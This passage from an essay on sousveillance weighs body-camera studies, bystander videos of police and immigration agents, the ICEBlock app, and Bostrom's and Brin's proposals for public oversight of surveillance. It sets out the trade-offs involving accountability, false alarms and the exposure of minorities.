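| Lum and colleagues, 2020: body cameras only | 30 | −6.8% (range −19.5 to +7.9) | −16.6% (range −30.0 to −0.7) |
| Jefferys and colleagues, 2025: several kinds of police reform, mostly body cameras | 18 | −11% (range −25 to +5) | −18% (range −39 to +12) |

Of these results, only the fall in complaints in the first review is statistically significant. In *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020) could not tell whether complaints fell because officers treated people better or because people became less willing to complain. They found some sign that cameras reduce force more where officers have little discretion over when to switch them on.

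Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, found that complaints and use of force fell by 31 per cent in the two trials where officers or departments took part voluntarily, but hardly at all where participation was compulsory. Two trials are too few to establish that this difference is real, but if it is, reforms work least well on the officers who most need them.

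These results are discouraging for Bostrom's plan to have software and human supervisors watch the freedom officers, but they don't directly test it. A body camera points away from the officer and the police department usually keeps the footage, whereas a citizen's phone points at the officer and doesn't belong to the department. Many officers like body cameras because they expect the footage to protect them from false complaints.

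### What bystanders have changed

The evidence on bystander videos of police comes from individual cases, because nobody can randomly assign bystanders to film. In May 2020 the Minneapolis police first described George Floyd's death as a "medical incident". A 17-year-old's phone video showed an officer kneeling on his neck for about nine minutes, and a jury convicted the officer of murder the following year. Juries do not always convict on video evidence. A Los Angeles resident filmed police beating Rodney King in 1991, but a state jury acquitted three of the four officers and could not agree on one charge against the fourth. A federal jury later convicted two of the four.

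Phone videos also contributed to the protests that led American police to adopt body cameras. Video has made it harder for officials to lie about particular incidents, but it has not visibly reduced the number of people police kill. Police in the United States killed more than 1,200 people in 2024, by the count Jefferys and colleagues use, no fewer than in the mid-2010s.

### Filming and tracking immigration agents

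Conflicts over American immigration enforcement in 2025 and 2026 have tested whether sousveillance works when the government resists it. Most federal appeals courts recognise a right to film police in public. But in July 2025 Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, gave videotaping agents during operations as an example of violence against them.

Many of the agents wore masks. According to 404 Media, they also had a phone app that could identify people from their faces. An agent could photograph a bystander and learn their name, while the bystander's video of the agent showed only a mask. This is Schneier's identity-card example with better technology. California passed a law against such masks in September 2025, and the federal government challenged it in court.

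In January 2026 federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed two American citizens, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, in separate incidents. Officials said that Pretti had approached agents with a handgun. Bystander videos showed him holding a phone he had been filming with, and an agent taking a gun from him before the shots. The government then replaced the operation's commander, promised body cameras for agents in the city and opened a civil rights investigation into Pretti's death. In Good's case, however, the FBI shut Minnesota's investigators out of its inquiry, so the state had the public videos but not the physical evidence or interviews with the agents.

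Tracking agents raises a different problem from filming them. ICEBlock, an iPhone app released in April 2025, let people report where they had just seen immigration agents. Apple removed it that October at the Justice Department's request, and its developer sued in December, arguing that the government had violated his freedom of speech. Officials said that such apps put agents in danger. They cited a September shooting at an immigration office in Dallas that killed two detainees, and said the gunman had looked up apps for tracking agents.

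A video posted an hour later can expose abuse almost as well as a live one, and it is much less useful to an attacker. But a delay would defeat the main purpose of ICEBlock, which was to help people avoid the agents.

### Would the public catch a lone attacker?

In Brin's open city, homes are off limits to the cameras. Bostrom's attacker would assemble an easy bomb at home, so the public would see him only when he carried it outside. People do sometimes notice an attack at that stage. In May 2010 street vendors in Times Square saw smoke coming from a parked car and alerted the police, who found a bomb, but the warning came in time only because the bomb had failed to explode.

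Some supporters of transparency would go further than Brin. An online essay with the same title as his book, *The Transparent Society*, argues that many kinds of evil would disappear along with privacy, and that this loss of privacy is acceptable. If everyone could look into every home, somebody might spot a bomb-maker, but anyone could also watch how he made the bomb. Complete transparency could therefore create the danger it is meant to prevent if the weapon's recipe is still secret.

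Crowds of amateur detectives also make mistakes. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, Reddit users searched through photographs and wrongly named a missing student as a suspect. His family endured the accusations while they were still looking for him, and he turned out to be dead.

Bostrom's panel of 100 random citizens, voting on anonymised recordings, would involve the public in a more orderly way. The detector in the earlier example raised 8 million false alarms a day. Showing each one to 100 people would mean 800 million viewings a day, so in a world of 8 billion, each person would watch a recording about once every ten days. At ten minutes per recording, that averages about a minute a day. The burden on each person is small, but the panels would take a hundred times as much labour as having one officer check each alarm.

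Ten votes are enough to release the original recording. If panel members vote independently, the chance of this depends on how many people in the population would find the recording suspicious:

| Share of people who would vote to investigate | Chance that at least ten of 100 do |
|---|---|
| 2% | Less than 0.01% |
| 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 15% | 94% |
| 20% | 99.8% |

The panel would therefore report nearly every plot that one person in five could recognise, but miss nearly every plot that only one in fifty could. It might well miss someone growing a dangerous microbe, because few people could tell the microbe from a harmless one. A panel of biologists would do better, but it would no longer represent the public.

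The panel would also restrain the authorities, who could not open a recording without its votes. But it can judge only the recordings it is sent, and whoever controls the software chooses those. They could flag a dissident's recordings again and again until ten people voted to investigate.

### When the neighbours can watch too

The low threshold would also let a small share of voters get people reported out of prejudice, because blurring a face does not hide a language, a style of dress or a prayer. If 15 per cent of people distrusted a religious minority enough to vote against anyone they saw praying, the panel would send 94 per cent of such recordings to the authorities. Requiring a majority of votes would protect the minority, but it would also let through any plot that most people failed to recognise.

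Giving everyone access to the cameras would expose minorities to private enemies as well as officials. In 2021 a Catholic news site, The Pillar, used commercially available phone data to link a senior American priest to a gay dating app and to gay bars, and he resigned. No government agency took part. Bostrom worries that people whose every act is recorded would have to fear an "outrage mob". Such a mob could also use the public cameras to find out where someone lived.

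Brin answers that people who can see will also catch those who spy on them. He compares society to a restaurant, where diners could easily stare at one another but mostly don't, because others would notice and disapprove. Paper screens between the tables would make it easier to eavesdrop unseen. But diners can catch someone staring because he is in the room with them, while people on a street can't see who is watching them through a camera from home.

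Brin sees some of these difficulties. He asks whether convicted criminals should have access to cameras that could help them follow someone home, and whether people would start wearing masks to escape face searches. In *On Surveillance and Privacy*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he accepts that giving this power to the whole public could go wrong in many ways, but he still prefers it to leaving the power with an elite, which he thinks history has shown to be disastrous.

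Social change may also depend on people being able to break rules unseen. Schneier argues in *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression* that cannabis became legal in some places only because people had first smoked it in private, found it fairly harmless and formed a movement. Gay people in countries that banned homosexuality likewise had to meet in secret before they could campaign in public, which would have been hard if every neighbour could watch them, even without police cameras.

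Citizens could watch the watchers without being exposed to each other. In Estonia, people can go online to see which officials have looked at their records in several government databases, and can ask why, but their neighbours can't see any of this. A similar log for surveillance cameras would let citizens challenge improper searches. But the police would not want a plotter to learn that they were investigating him, so they would have to delay or hide some entries. An outside body would then have to check that they were not also hiding their own abuses.
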